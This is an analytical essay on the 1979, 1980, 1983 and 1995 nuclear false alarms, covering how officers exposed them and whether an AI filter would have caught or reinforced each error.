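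Statements from 1979 do not settle whether Brzezinski took the call in November. According to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), defense officials told reporters that the alarm had come in the morning, that staff had treated it skeptically, and that it was not urgent enough to notify top officials. In a message quoted in the notes to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then complained to Carter that no responsible official had been informed. If Brzezinski did take the call in November, the defense officials misled the reporters.

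Whenever the incident took place, Gates's account is that Brzezinski believed what he heard until someone with access to other sensors corrected it. His own doubt did not stop him, and he had no sensor display in his bedroom. The story is secondhand, but it supports Lin's point that a person who depends on a single source has no basis for judging it.

### June 1980

The false alarms of 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip in the device that assembled NORAD's test messages. NORAD sent these messages continuously to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different posts received different numbers.

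The device came after the computer that analyzed the sensor data, and NORAD's own display got its information by another route. NORAD's staff therefore never saw the false attacks and had no screen showing what they were sending to everyone else.

The first sign of the fault came on May 28. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's June 7 memo to Carter, reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the backup post's display showed 9,000. The figures vanished before anyone acted on them, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

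The fault returned on June 3 and lasted much longer. Most of the times in the table come from *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980). In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig combined it with other documents and found that the times in these sources differ by about a minute in places.

| Eastern time | False data on the displays | What people did |
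|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display had cleared | Crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles | The Pentagon called a missile display conference |
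| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally answered that there was no attack |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that three observations had convinced them the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers from NORAD did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the numbers received at different command posts varied widely.

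The first observation required little understanding of the computer. Brown explained that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so their absence made the duty officers aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false. The second required some knowledge of what an attack should look like. At one point, for instance, the display indicated that all 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed, which an officer in the Pentagon could safely disbelieve because the building was undamaged. The third was possible only because the posts were in contact with each other.

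The officers checked the sensors, where a real attack would very probably have shown up, so they did more than guess correctly. This account comes from later interviews with the Air Force's own staff, but the technical explanation of the fault supports it.

#### Why it took 32 minutes

The command posts recognized the false data quickly but took half an hour to finish responding. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the conference to the threat assessment level "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference automatically triggers other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had called the information false, and stayed in the air for several hours.

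Podvig finds the senators' explanation "way too generous". He argues that if everyone already believed the data were wrong, the Pentagon had no good reason to call even the lower-level conference, let alone the higher one. He also points out that the formal "no" at 2:54 added nothing to what NORAD had been telling the other posts since 2:28 or earlier. In his view, the officers followed the checklist despite their doubt.

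SAC's actions are easier to defend. Its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any sign of an attack, however doubtful. Brown (1980) explained why to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, and they would survive an attack only if they took off before the missiles arrived. Crews could start the engines with little effort and easily shut them down again, so SAC had decided in advance not to wait for anyone to believe the warning.

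#### The trap that failed

After June 3, NORAD's engineers installed a software change that was supposed to recognize the error if it recurred, interrupt the transmission and alert the staff. They also returned the computers to their June 3 configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of June 6, and the software change failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup post's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

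The trap was the closest thing in these events to an automatic filter for false alarms, though AI filters work quite differently. It failed within three days on the fault it was built to catch, and Brown did not tell Carter why. Podvig notes that randomly inserted 2s do not quite explain the 6 missiles on June 6 or the 9,000 on May 28, so the engineers may not have fully understood the fault when they wrote the trap. Brown reported that the suspect chip did not fail again in later tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

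Staff handled the false alarm on June 6 better than the one three days before. The Pentagon called a missile display conference after two minutes, NORAD immediately expressed no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended about four minutes after the alarm began. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, confirms that the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference, although a later audit by Congress's General Accounting Office lists it as one that did. The staff had an advantage because they had just seen the same fault and some of them were trying to reproduce it. SAC still stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

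### Human safeguards and organizational failure

Brown drew a reassuring lesson from these alarms. After November 1979 he praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". On June 7, 1980, he told Carter that he considered the situation very serious and had even less confidence in the computers than before, but that he remained confident in the people. A week later he suggested telling the press that the "human safeguards" would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and that there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irretrievable action.

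Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They judged that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the electronic part of the system.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, attributed the same events to organizational failure. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, which defense officials avoided facing by blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. He saw the alarms as "normal accidents", which can be expected in complex systems. Because nothing terrible had happened, officials persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

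What NORAD knew before the first alarm is good evidence for Sagan's view. Its officers told Hart that they had recognized the danger of testing software on the live computer and had asked for a separate one, but were refused for "lack of funds". After the alarm, the Air Force paid for a separate test center. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the audit that miscounted the June conferences, put the center's cost at $16 million. It also found that NORAD had made too few software checks on its outgoing warnings before June 1980, and that the November and June alarms were preventable. In the 1970s the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had required NORAD to use standard military computers, which had so little capacity that NORAD had to postpone 49 of its missile-warning requirements.

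Sagan also argued that the same faults could have had worse results at another time, such as during a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries. This is a serious objection to Brown's "no chance". The officers' best evidence that the alarms were false was that the sensors showed nothing. During a Soviet test, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the officers would have had to decide whether those launches were part of the attack shown on the other display. The Kuril Islands exercise, which on its own led to a threat assessment conference, took place less than three months before the June alarms.

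Neither Brown nor Sagan can prove the point from these cases, because both are partly discussing alarms that did not happen. But Brown credits human judgment with much of what, by his own account, the sensors and their direct lines made possible. People could overrule the computer in November 1979 and June 1980 because someone had already built a way to bypass it.

The 1979 and 1980 false warnings mostly support the system view. The data in front of the officers contradicted each other almost at once, so the officers did not have to rely on a deep understanding of the machine. The daily conferences may have helped by keeping officers in practice at comparing displays, as Bainbridge would predict, but none of the investigations tested this.

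#### Too much doubt or too little

Brown also worried about the opposite mistake, the cry-wolf effect. In the June 7 memo, he told Carter that he was determined to prevent "the experience of repeated false alarms" from causing someone to ignore a real attack warning. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, raised a related concern in a State Department memo (1979) after the November alarm. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" with which people handled them.

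The false alarms do not seem to have had this cry-wolf effect at SAC by June 6. The duty officer sounded the alarm again within about two minutes, although everyone had good reason to suspect the computer. Podvig thinks this shows too little doubt, and he wishes someone had thought twice before sending the crews out. Someone who shared Brown's fear might find it comforting. A rule that requires the same first step every time protects against the cry-wolf effect by keeping officers' doubts about the warnings out of that step.

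The military then changed the rule so that, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare data directly from the sensors with NORAD's data before alerting the bombers. The NORAD talking paper describes the new condition for alerting them as either sufficient confidence from NORAD or direct data from the sensors. NORAD also got a screen that showed its outgoing messages, and it stopped using a blank attack warning to test the lines. The command posts had a permanently open voice line for identifying false displays.

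Under the new rule, the checklist included the comparison that had exposed the false alarms, so an officer no longer had to think of it or particularly distrust the computer. Making the comparison would take up some of the few minutes that the bombers had to escape if the attack was real.

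## What exposed the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995

In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers could compare a false display with data straight from the sensors. Stanislav Petrov could not do that on September 26, 1983, because a satellite sensor itself had detected something that resembled missiles, and no radar could yet have confirmed or contradicted it. He had to judge the alarm mostly from what he knew about American strategy and Soviet equipment. On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket, but people were wrong about what it might be.

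### How sunlight set off the alarm in 1983

A radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon, so the radars around the Soviet Union could give its leaders no more than about 15 minutes' warning. The Soviet Union built the Oko satellites to detect the launch itself and extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

American warning satellites look down on almost the whole Earth, but the Oko satellites looked sideways at the American missile fields from high above northern Europe. The fields lay near the edge of the visible Earth, so a rising missile soon stood out against black space. The angle also reduced interference from reflected sunlight, which can look like a missile's exhaust to an infrared detector. Sunlight reflected from low clouds or snow weakened as it crossed a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the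 satellite.

Forden and colleagues believe that the detectors also admitted only a narrow band of infrared, at a wavelength of either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Gases in missile exhaust glow strongly at these wavelengths, while the same gases in cold air absorb sunlight. The design reduced false alarms but delayed detection. A missile became visible at 2.7 micrometers only after climbing 10 to 15 kilometers, and at 4.3 micrometers only after climbing 30 to 40.

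Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometers up, near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues guess that there were high clouds over the base. Light from clouds at that height passed through much less air that could absorb it. Near the autumn equinox, the angles also let the clouds reflect sunlight like mirrors instead of scattering it in every direction as usual. As one cloud after another reflected sunlight, the computer reported one launch, then two, and eventually five.

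*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a Soviet commission reached a compatible conclusion, finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same missile fields from a very different angle, using another satellite over the Atlantic. Both satellites would use infrared, so they would not satisfy the rule of dual phenomenology. But the sun could not dazzle both at once, so the second satellite provides an independent check against this particular error.

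### Petrov's reasons

About 120 people were on duty with Petrov in the bunker south of Moscow, according to an interview with him published in the Sun Journal in 2004. A siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". As the count rose, the message changed to "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. About five minutes into the alarm, Petrov decided it was false and reported this to his superiors.

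In later years, Stanislav Petrov and people who wrote about him gave at least six reasons why he doubted the 1983 alarm. Each reason is evidence of a false alarm only to the extent that a real attack would have looked different.

The best-known clue in 1983 was the number of missiles. Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds at once, and Forden quotes him in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The small number was strong evidence against an all-out surprise attack, but weaker evidence against a limited or accidental launch. Chatham House, in a set of case studies of nuclear near misses, considers that nobody could completely rule out a limited first strike that night. The count had also risen from one to five within minutes, and Petrov could not be sure it would stop there. How much the number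 should have reassured him depends on how likely five real launches were compared with five false ones.

All the reported launches came from a single base, while a first strike would have used several missile fields. This was also evidence of a false alarm, but it largely repeated the first reason, because both depend on the assumption that an American attack would be massive. It also hinted that the cause might be local, such as the weather over Montana.

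Petrov also knew that Oko was new and unreliable. The military had formally accepted it only in December 1982, and Chatham House notes that 12 of its satellites had already failed. That was a sound reason to give its alarm less weight, but it would have applied equally to its warning of a real attack.

The fourth and strangest reason is that Petrov's console rated the warning's reliability at the highest level. He said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get that rating, and that he was not sure this was possible under the circumstances. If he was right, the top rating was a sign of a fault, but only someone who knew the software well would have noticed. Anyone else would have taken it as a reason to believe the warning. Even Petrov, in a 2015 conversation reported in Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), cited the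 satellites' "highest degree of certainty" to explain how serious the warning had seemed.

The satellites also sent a picture that operators could inspect. Podvig writes that this visual check did not confirm the launches, but Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented one. If the operators had a clear view and saw no exhaust plumes, that may have been the best evidence they had, because the computer had misinterpreted the light. If they could not see the missile fields clearly, they would have seen no plumes during a real attack either.

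Finally, Petrov said that ground radars had shown no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). But when he made his decision, the radar screens would have been empty even if the attack were real, because missiles launched from Montana would still have been below the horizon after five or even ten minutes. He would have had to wait about another ten minutes for the radars to provide any evidence. Empty screens were much stronger evidence of a false alarm in November 1979, when NORAD's display showed submarine-launched missiles that American radars should already have detected.

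The firmest evidence that the alarm was false was the size and origin of the supposed attack, which Petrov could interpret without knowing anything about computers. His knowledge of Oko gave him more reason to doubt the alarm, if he remembered the reliability reading correctly.

#### A coin toss, reported firmly

Petrov did not find these reasons conclusive. He told the BBC and *Time* that he had put the odds at 50-50, and he told the *Sun Journal* that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

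According to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), Stanislav Petrov insisted until the end of his life that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic. "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III," he said. This is a reason to prefer one mistake over another, but it isn't evidence about whether missiles were in the air. Someone who thinks the odds are even may reasonably choose to risk missing an attack rather than risk starting a war.

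Petrov did not tell his superiors about the even odds, however. The *Sun Journal* describes him reporting a false alarm "in a firm voice". He was doing a form of triage himself, because he attached an assessment to the alarm before more senior officers decided what to do. If the missiles had been real, his confident assessment would have been wrong, and his superiors could not have told from it how unsure he was.

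#### Was it because he was an engineer?

Petrov was deputy head of the department that developed the warning system's algorithms, and he spent most of his time adjusting its software. According to Chatham House, he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks and was covering for a sick colleague that night. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who had met him, thought that Petrov, unlike other officers, had not been conditioned to accept a computer's assessment as final. Petrov likewise told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

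Nobody can test that claim, and the details vary. The *Sun Journal* describes him as a military engineer, trained in Kiev, who had written the emergency protocol himself. There is also some evidence that other Soviet officers could doubt a machine. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, while the others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Podvig also found that operators throughout the warning system knew its equipment was unreliable and tended to interpret odd signals with that in mind.

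The Rocket Forces had to judge an order to raise their alert level, which is easier to dismiss than a warning of five missile launches. But these officers were not all software engineers, so a general habit of distrust may explain some of the doubt that people usually attribute to Petrov's education.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, a biographical page, repeats his nickname, "the man who saved the world from nuclear war". The BBC article states that Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and Time states that Soviet leaders would have launched while the American missiles were still in the air. Both accounts assume that the Soviet Union had a policy of launch on warning.

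Podvig argues that it did not. In the late 1960s, a high-level commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with the weapons that survived. Planners considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so Soviet leaders could afford to wait. They also had little choice, because their radars would have detected an attack too late for them to make a considered decision. Podvig reconstructs the procedure as follows:

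1. The warning system raises an alarm and indicates its scale, such as a single target or a massive launch. The alarm passes through the command centers of the early-warning army and the Air Defense Forces to the General Staff.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call with the country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree to, the leaders use their briefcase terminals, called Cheget, to send a *preliminary command*. This does not launch anything. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command makes it possible to send them one.
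4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally from the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
5. The leaders can then order a launch, or decide not to.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still in progress. That would have shortened the wait, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions. If Podvig is right, the worst likely result of Petrov confirming the five launches was a preliminary command. Podvig has found no evidence that the General Staff considered sending one. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

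Petrov may not have been able to hold the warning back. Forden and colleagues suggested in a 2000 article that it had gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov seemed to recall officers there calling him for more information. Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), which reprints part of that article, states in a closing note that the transmission was automatic. In his 2025 paper, Podvig considers this likely and adds that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. The BBC's statement that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors would then be misleading, since they would already have had the alarm and he would have supplied the judgment that it was false.

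Podvig's account of the procedure rests largely on books and interviews by people who worked on the system, since few documents are available. He accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, though extremely risky. Dvorkin (2015), a Russian general who had directed a Defense Ministry research institute, lists launch-on-warning strikes among the three types of nuclear strike the Cold War produced. But his list covers both superpowers and does not show that Soviet leaders would have launched because of five satellite detections. In Frontline's *how close did we come?*, a set of interviews about 1995, Dvorkin said that no president would launch on a warning of one missile, or even two or three.

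A preliminary command would still have been alarming in the autumn of 1983, when relations with the United States were at their worst in two decades. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending one was not very high because it was not a launch order. The command would also have authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Forden warns that Soviet leaders might have mistakenly launched their own missiles if the clouds had produced hundreds of apparent launches. So many apparent launches would also have removed Petrov's best reason for doubt.

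Petrov therefore deserves credit for his good judgment, even though his superiors would probably have reached the right conclusion if he had judged wrongly. He could not know that, and he decided within minutes, after the equipment had passed its checks. His report helped his superiors to reach the right conclusion. Podvig thinks it took "courage and guts" to contradict a computerized system of which the Soviets were fiercely proud. The army reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his logbook up to date during the alarm.

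The 1983 Soviet alarm supports the erosion view better than the American alarms do. The satellite data were consistent with a small attack, no other sensor could yet contradict them, and Petrov's knowledge of the satellite system influenced his decision. But the military doctrine that the system view emphasizes probably did more to prevent a launch.

That protection may be weaker today. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as a condition that could lead to nuclear use, and in 2024 the government added a massive attack by aircraft and other means. Podvig suspects that these statements are partly meant to keep opponents uncertain and that the underlying procedure has changed little. He writes that a real move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

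### January 25, 1995

The rocket that set off the 1995 alarm was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, within view of a Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula.

Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The Black Brant dropped the first two of its four stages before it rose above the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view behind the fourth, where it looked like a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage's speed and height resembled those of a Trident during its second-stage burn, and the rocket ejected its nose cone at about the moment a Trident would. Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that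 the radar's computers had been programmed to sound an alarm when these features appeared together.

The rocket crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow, so it could seem threatening even though it was alone and flying away from Russia. The Russian military had considered that an attack might begin with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, to blind its radars to the missiles that followed.

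In 1995, the Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket and its path. The alarm was false because the rocket was scientific and not part of an attack, which no measurement of its speed or height could have revealed. Similarly, some computer-security alerts have an innocent business explanation that the sensor cannot detect.

Norway had supplied that information several times. In December 1994, its foreign ministry sent a letter to foreign embassies in Oslo about launches planned between January 15 and February 10. According to Higgins in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a newspaper report from the week after the launch, Norway also posted a notice to airmen and announced the exact time and place by radio on the day. A Russian scientist was among the visitors at the range. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not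 the early-warning command center either. Chatham House records several versions of where it got lost, including an error at the Russian foreign ministry. The site had launched 606 rockets without causing such a scare, but this one was much larger than the earlier ones.

The Russians had no notice to consult, but they had two other sources of reassurance. They could keep tracking the rocket, and officers later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that its course toward Spitsbergen had shown them it was no danger to Russia. The early-warning satellites could also monitor the missile fields in the United States, where nothing had been launched. The absence of launches was independent evidence against the theory of a blinding explosion, which made sense only if other missiles were about to follow. But the satellites could not reliably detect Tridents launched from the oceans. Forden and colleagues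 suggest that this gap explains reports that the Russians followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

No single person is known to have played the role in 1995 that Petrov played in 1983. Officers needed a few minutes to watch where the rocket went, and the known accounts explain the outcome without assuming that anyone distrusted the radar.

### The dispute over how dangerous 1995 was

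The day after the launch, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told journalists that the rocket had led him to use his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He said he had contacted his commanders and tracked the rocket throughout its flight. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, accepted this account. In a passage reproduced in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, he called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because no leader had opened such a briefcase in response to a perceived attack before.

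A history page from EUCOM, the US military's European Command, states that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Wright (2015) writes in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that the experiment led Russia to prepare for one. Kirkus Reviews took a book by Pry seriously but said he tends to describe each crisis as the most dangerous ever.

People with some knowledge of the Russian system gave very different accounts of how far the alarm went.

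| Person | How far the alarm went | How dangerous it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pry | Yeltsin opened the briefcase believing the threat was real | The most dangerous moment of the missile age | Russia Matters |
| Nikolai Sokov, former Russian diplomat | Automatically up to the briefcase, but reportedly not to launch crews | Alert over within minutes | Russia Matters |
| Eugene Habiger, American general | The duty officer's checklist required him to notify the president; no forces changed their alert status | Not a concern | Frontline |
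| Dvorkin | The president received the information | No retaliation considered | Frontline |
| Podvig | Probably to the early-warning army's command center, and very unlikely to Yeltsin | "3 out of 10" | Russia Matters |

Podvig's main argument is that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day. He also cites correspondence with Blair suggesting that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. If so, Yeltsin may have presented a demonstration as a real emergency. Two days after the launch, a reporter for the newspaper *Kommersant* had already suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons while the war in Chechnya was damaging the army's reputation. Higgins found Western military observers in Moscow who thought Yeltsin might have invented the story.

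The staging is plausible but unproven. Sokov, Habiger and Dvorkin all believed that the alarm reached the president or his briefcase, but none thought it brought Russia close to a launch. In the 2000 article with Forden and Postol, Podvig himself once accepted that Yeltsin was involved. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005) notes that ten years later, Russia had still not officially disclosed the details.

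Pry's conclusion would be doubtful even if the briefcase did open. Under the procedure described above, opening it would start a conversation that might lead to a preliminary command, and Podvig knows of no account in which the leaders sent one. Blair disagreed about the doctrine, telling Frontline that Russia relied on launching quickly and that there was "definitely a risk" of a mistaken launch, a risk that could have been very high in a worse political climate. His warning about a crisis is more persuasive than the claim that Russia nearly attacked in January 1995. Russia's relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, and it had signed several agreements to reduce nuclear tensions.

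### What the record leaves out

Most of the evidence about Soviet and Russian alarms comes from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. The 1983 alarm became public only in the 1990s, when General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile-defense forces, mentioned it in his memoirs. Petrov gave the interviews quoted here many years after the event. By the time he spoke to Time in 2015, 32 years after the alarm, he had told the story often and become famous for it. His explanations shifted between logic and instinct, and he may have honestly misremembered his reasons for a decision he made in five minutes.

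The best-remembered alarms are also unrepresentative. A story with a hero, a president or a 46-cent chip spreads more easily than one in which a headquarters cancels a false alarm. On January 13, 1978, while showing the system to a senior party official, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated attack from China reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. Podvig reports that the early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, the system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither story centers on one person like Petrov, and both are much less well known.

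People who handled an alarm badly had good reasons to say nothing, and secrecy made that easy. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known. That may be true of alarms that reached the top, but if a local officer believed a false warning for ten minutes before someone corrected him, there might be no record of it.

Lists of nuclear false alarms also exclude mistakes with other weapons, some of which nobody corrected in time. On September 1, 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's shift, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger plane that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Ground controllers had mistaken it on radar for an American reconnaissance aircraft. According to Chatham House, the pilot reported seeing flashing lights, but the controllers did not reconsider.

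None of the warnings of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 coincided with a real attack, so these cases cannot show how often the same doubt would have led someone to dismiss a genuine warning.

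## Would an AI filter have stopped these alarms or strengthened them?

No missile warning system had an AI filter in 1979, 1980, 1983 or 1995. But the records show roughly where each error arose, so one can work out what a filter would have output, given its position, inputs and training. Whether an officer would have accepted that output is a separate question.

### 1979 and 1980

In November 1979, simulated attack data reached NORAD's live display. Suppose a filter trained to recognize attacks had received the same data. Because there were no real attacks to train it on, its developers would have used simulations, probably ones much like the test that caused the alarm. The filter would therefore have scored the data as almost certainly a real attack, and the officers would have had two systems indicating an attack on the basis of the same false data.

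A filter that also read the direct lines from the satellites and radars would have found no launches and no tracks for the more than 200 missiles reported. That mismatch was enough to reject the warning. A short conventional program could find it without AI by comparing the two counts.

Lin predicts that an AI combining all the American sensors would almost certainly have accepted this alarm. That prediction therefore also assumes that the simulated data would have replaced the sensors' own data before reaching the AI, but in 1979 the simulation entered later than that. The prediction is more plausible for a future system. To test an AI that reads raw sensor data, engineers have to feed it simulated sensor data. If that data leaked into live operation, every input to the AI could show the same false attack. Officers could then expose the error only if they could still see the sensor data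 without going through the AI.

In June 1980, the faulty chip was downstream of the computer that analyzed the sensor data. A filter working on that analysis would have correctly output "no attack", but the false messages would still have gone out. If the filter's output had been sent in the same messages, the chip might have corrupted that too.

The filter would have helped only if it ran at the receiving end, in Nebraska or the Pentagon, and compared the incoming messages with direct sensor data or with what the other command posts were receiving. It is harder to guess what a filter would have done with the messages alone. It might have rated them as probably false, because missile counts that jumped from 2 to 200 to 2,020 fit no sensible attack plan. But it might also have rated them as credible, because they had the format of a genuine warning and the numbers were large. The conventional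 software trap that NORAD installed after June 3 failed to catch the fault it was written for, which is a reason not to assume that an AI filter would have rejected the messages.

### 1983

The Soviet warning computer already did some filtering, if Petrov was right that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get the top reliability rating. An AI given the same infrared data might have done better if its training data included correctly labeled examples of sunlight reflected from high clouds at that angle. It could then have rejected the alarm within seconds, and with better reason than Petrov had.

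But the alignment of sun, clouds and satellite was unusual and the system was new, so the developers would probably have had few or no such examples. Oko's designers had also chosen a viewing angle and probably a wavelength that made missile exhaust stand out from almost everything else. A filter trained without examples of the exception would probably have classified a bright, unfamiliar spot as a missile, as the computer did, because a missile would have been the closest match.

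A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much weight that agreement deserved. Suppose the odds of an attack just before the alarm were one in a million, and the alarm sounds in 99% of attacks and in 0.01% of comparable periods without one. The alarm is then 9,900 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. Multiplying the starting odds by 9,900 gives 0.0099, or about 1 to 101, so the chance of an attack after the alarm is only about 1%, even though such a detector would be excellent.

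The computer then reports a second launch, but this report isn't independent of the first, because the same satellite is viewing the same clouds a little later. A program that treats it as independent multiplies by 9,900 again and gets odds of about 98 to 1, a 99% chance of attack. Counting all five reports this way gives odds of about 95 trillion to 1. The correct multiplier for the second report compares how often a second report follows the first in a real attack with how often one follows a false first report. If sunlight caused the first report, it will very probably cause another, so the second adds almost no evidence of an attack.

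| Share of false alarms followed by a second false alarm | Multiplier for the second alarm | Chance of attack after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 9,900 | 99% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 99% (shared cause) | 1 | 1% |

The multiplier also falls if the second alarm comes from an AI filter that analyzes the same infrared picture, because one patch of sunlight may cause a false alarm in both the computer and the filter. Engineers would need a collection of the computer's past false alarms to measure how often this happens, and a new system has few of them.

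The number of missiles was a separate piece of evidence. If a false alarm is 50 times more likely than a real attack to look like only five missiles, the odds of an attack fall from 0.0099 to about 0.0002, which is a 0.02% chance, or 1 in 5,000. That factor came from Petrov's knowledge of American strategy, and the infrared data could not provide it. Developers could build it into a filter, but they would have to choose a number for how likely a small attack is. With a factor of 5 instead of 50, the chance of an attack would be 0.2%.

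The starting odds have an even larger effect. Someone who put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand in the tense autumn of 1983 would raise it to 91% after the first alarm, and accounting for the small number of missiles would lower it only to 17%. Petrov himself put the odds at even. An AI could do this arithmetic perfectly, but its answer would still depend mostly on a starting figure that nobody can measure.

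### 1995

The Russian radar tracked the Norwegian rocket correctly in January 1995. A filter given only that track would have compared it with known missiles and found a good match for a Trident. Making the filter better at recognizing missiles would not have stopped the alarm, and might have raised the match score.

A filter with access to the launch notices could have produced the opposite result. Software can easily match tracks against such notices, a tedious task for people. But the Russian military would first have had to connect the filter to the notices. Norway's letter apparently never reached the radar's operators, which suggests that making this connection would have been harder than the matching.

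A filter also shouldn't dismiss every announced launch, because an attacker could announce a research flight. It would have to check that the rocket was following the announced course, which takes some minutes of tracking, and the Russian officers already spent those minutes watching the rocket.

### Training for an attack that has never happened

Better recognition of the signal alone might have been enough to stop the false alarm only in 1983. In the other cases, the filter would have needed data from outside the stream that contained the error, or knowledge of the rocket's purpose.

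Developers have plenty of real data for training software to recognize missiles, because countries test missiles, launch satellites and fire rockets in wars. US Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents a month, according to C4ISRNET, a defense news site. But no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, and *Out of the Loop Again* points to the shortage of data on nuclear war as a problem for training AI. Developers have to rely on simulations to teach software which launches amount to a nuclear attack, and these simulations reflect planners' assumptions about what an enemy would do. A filter trained only on simulations of massive raids could score a small real attack as a false alarm.

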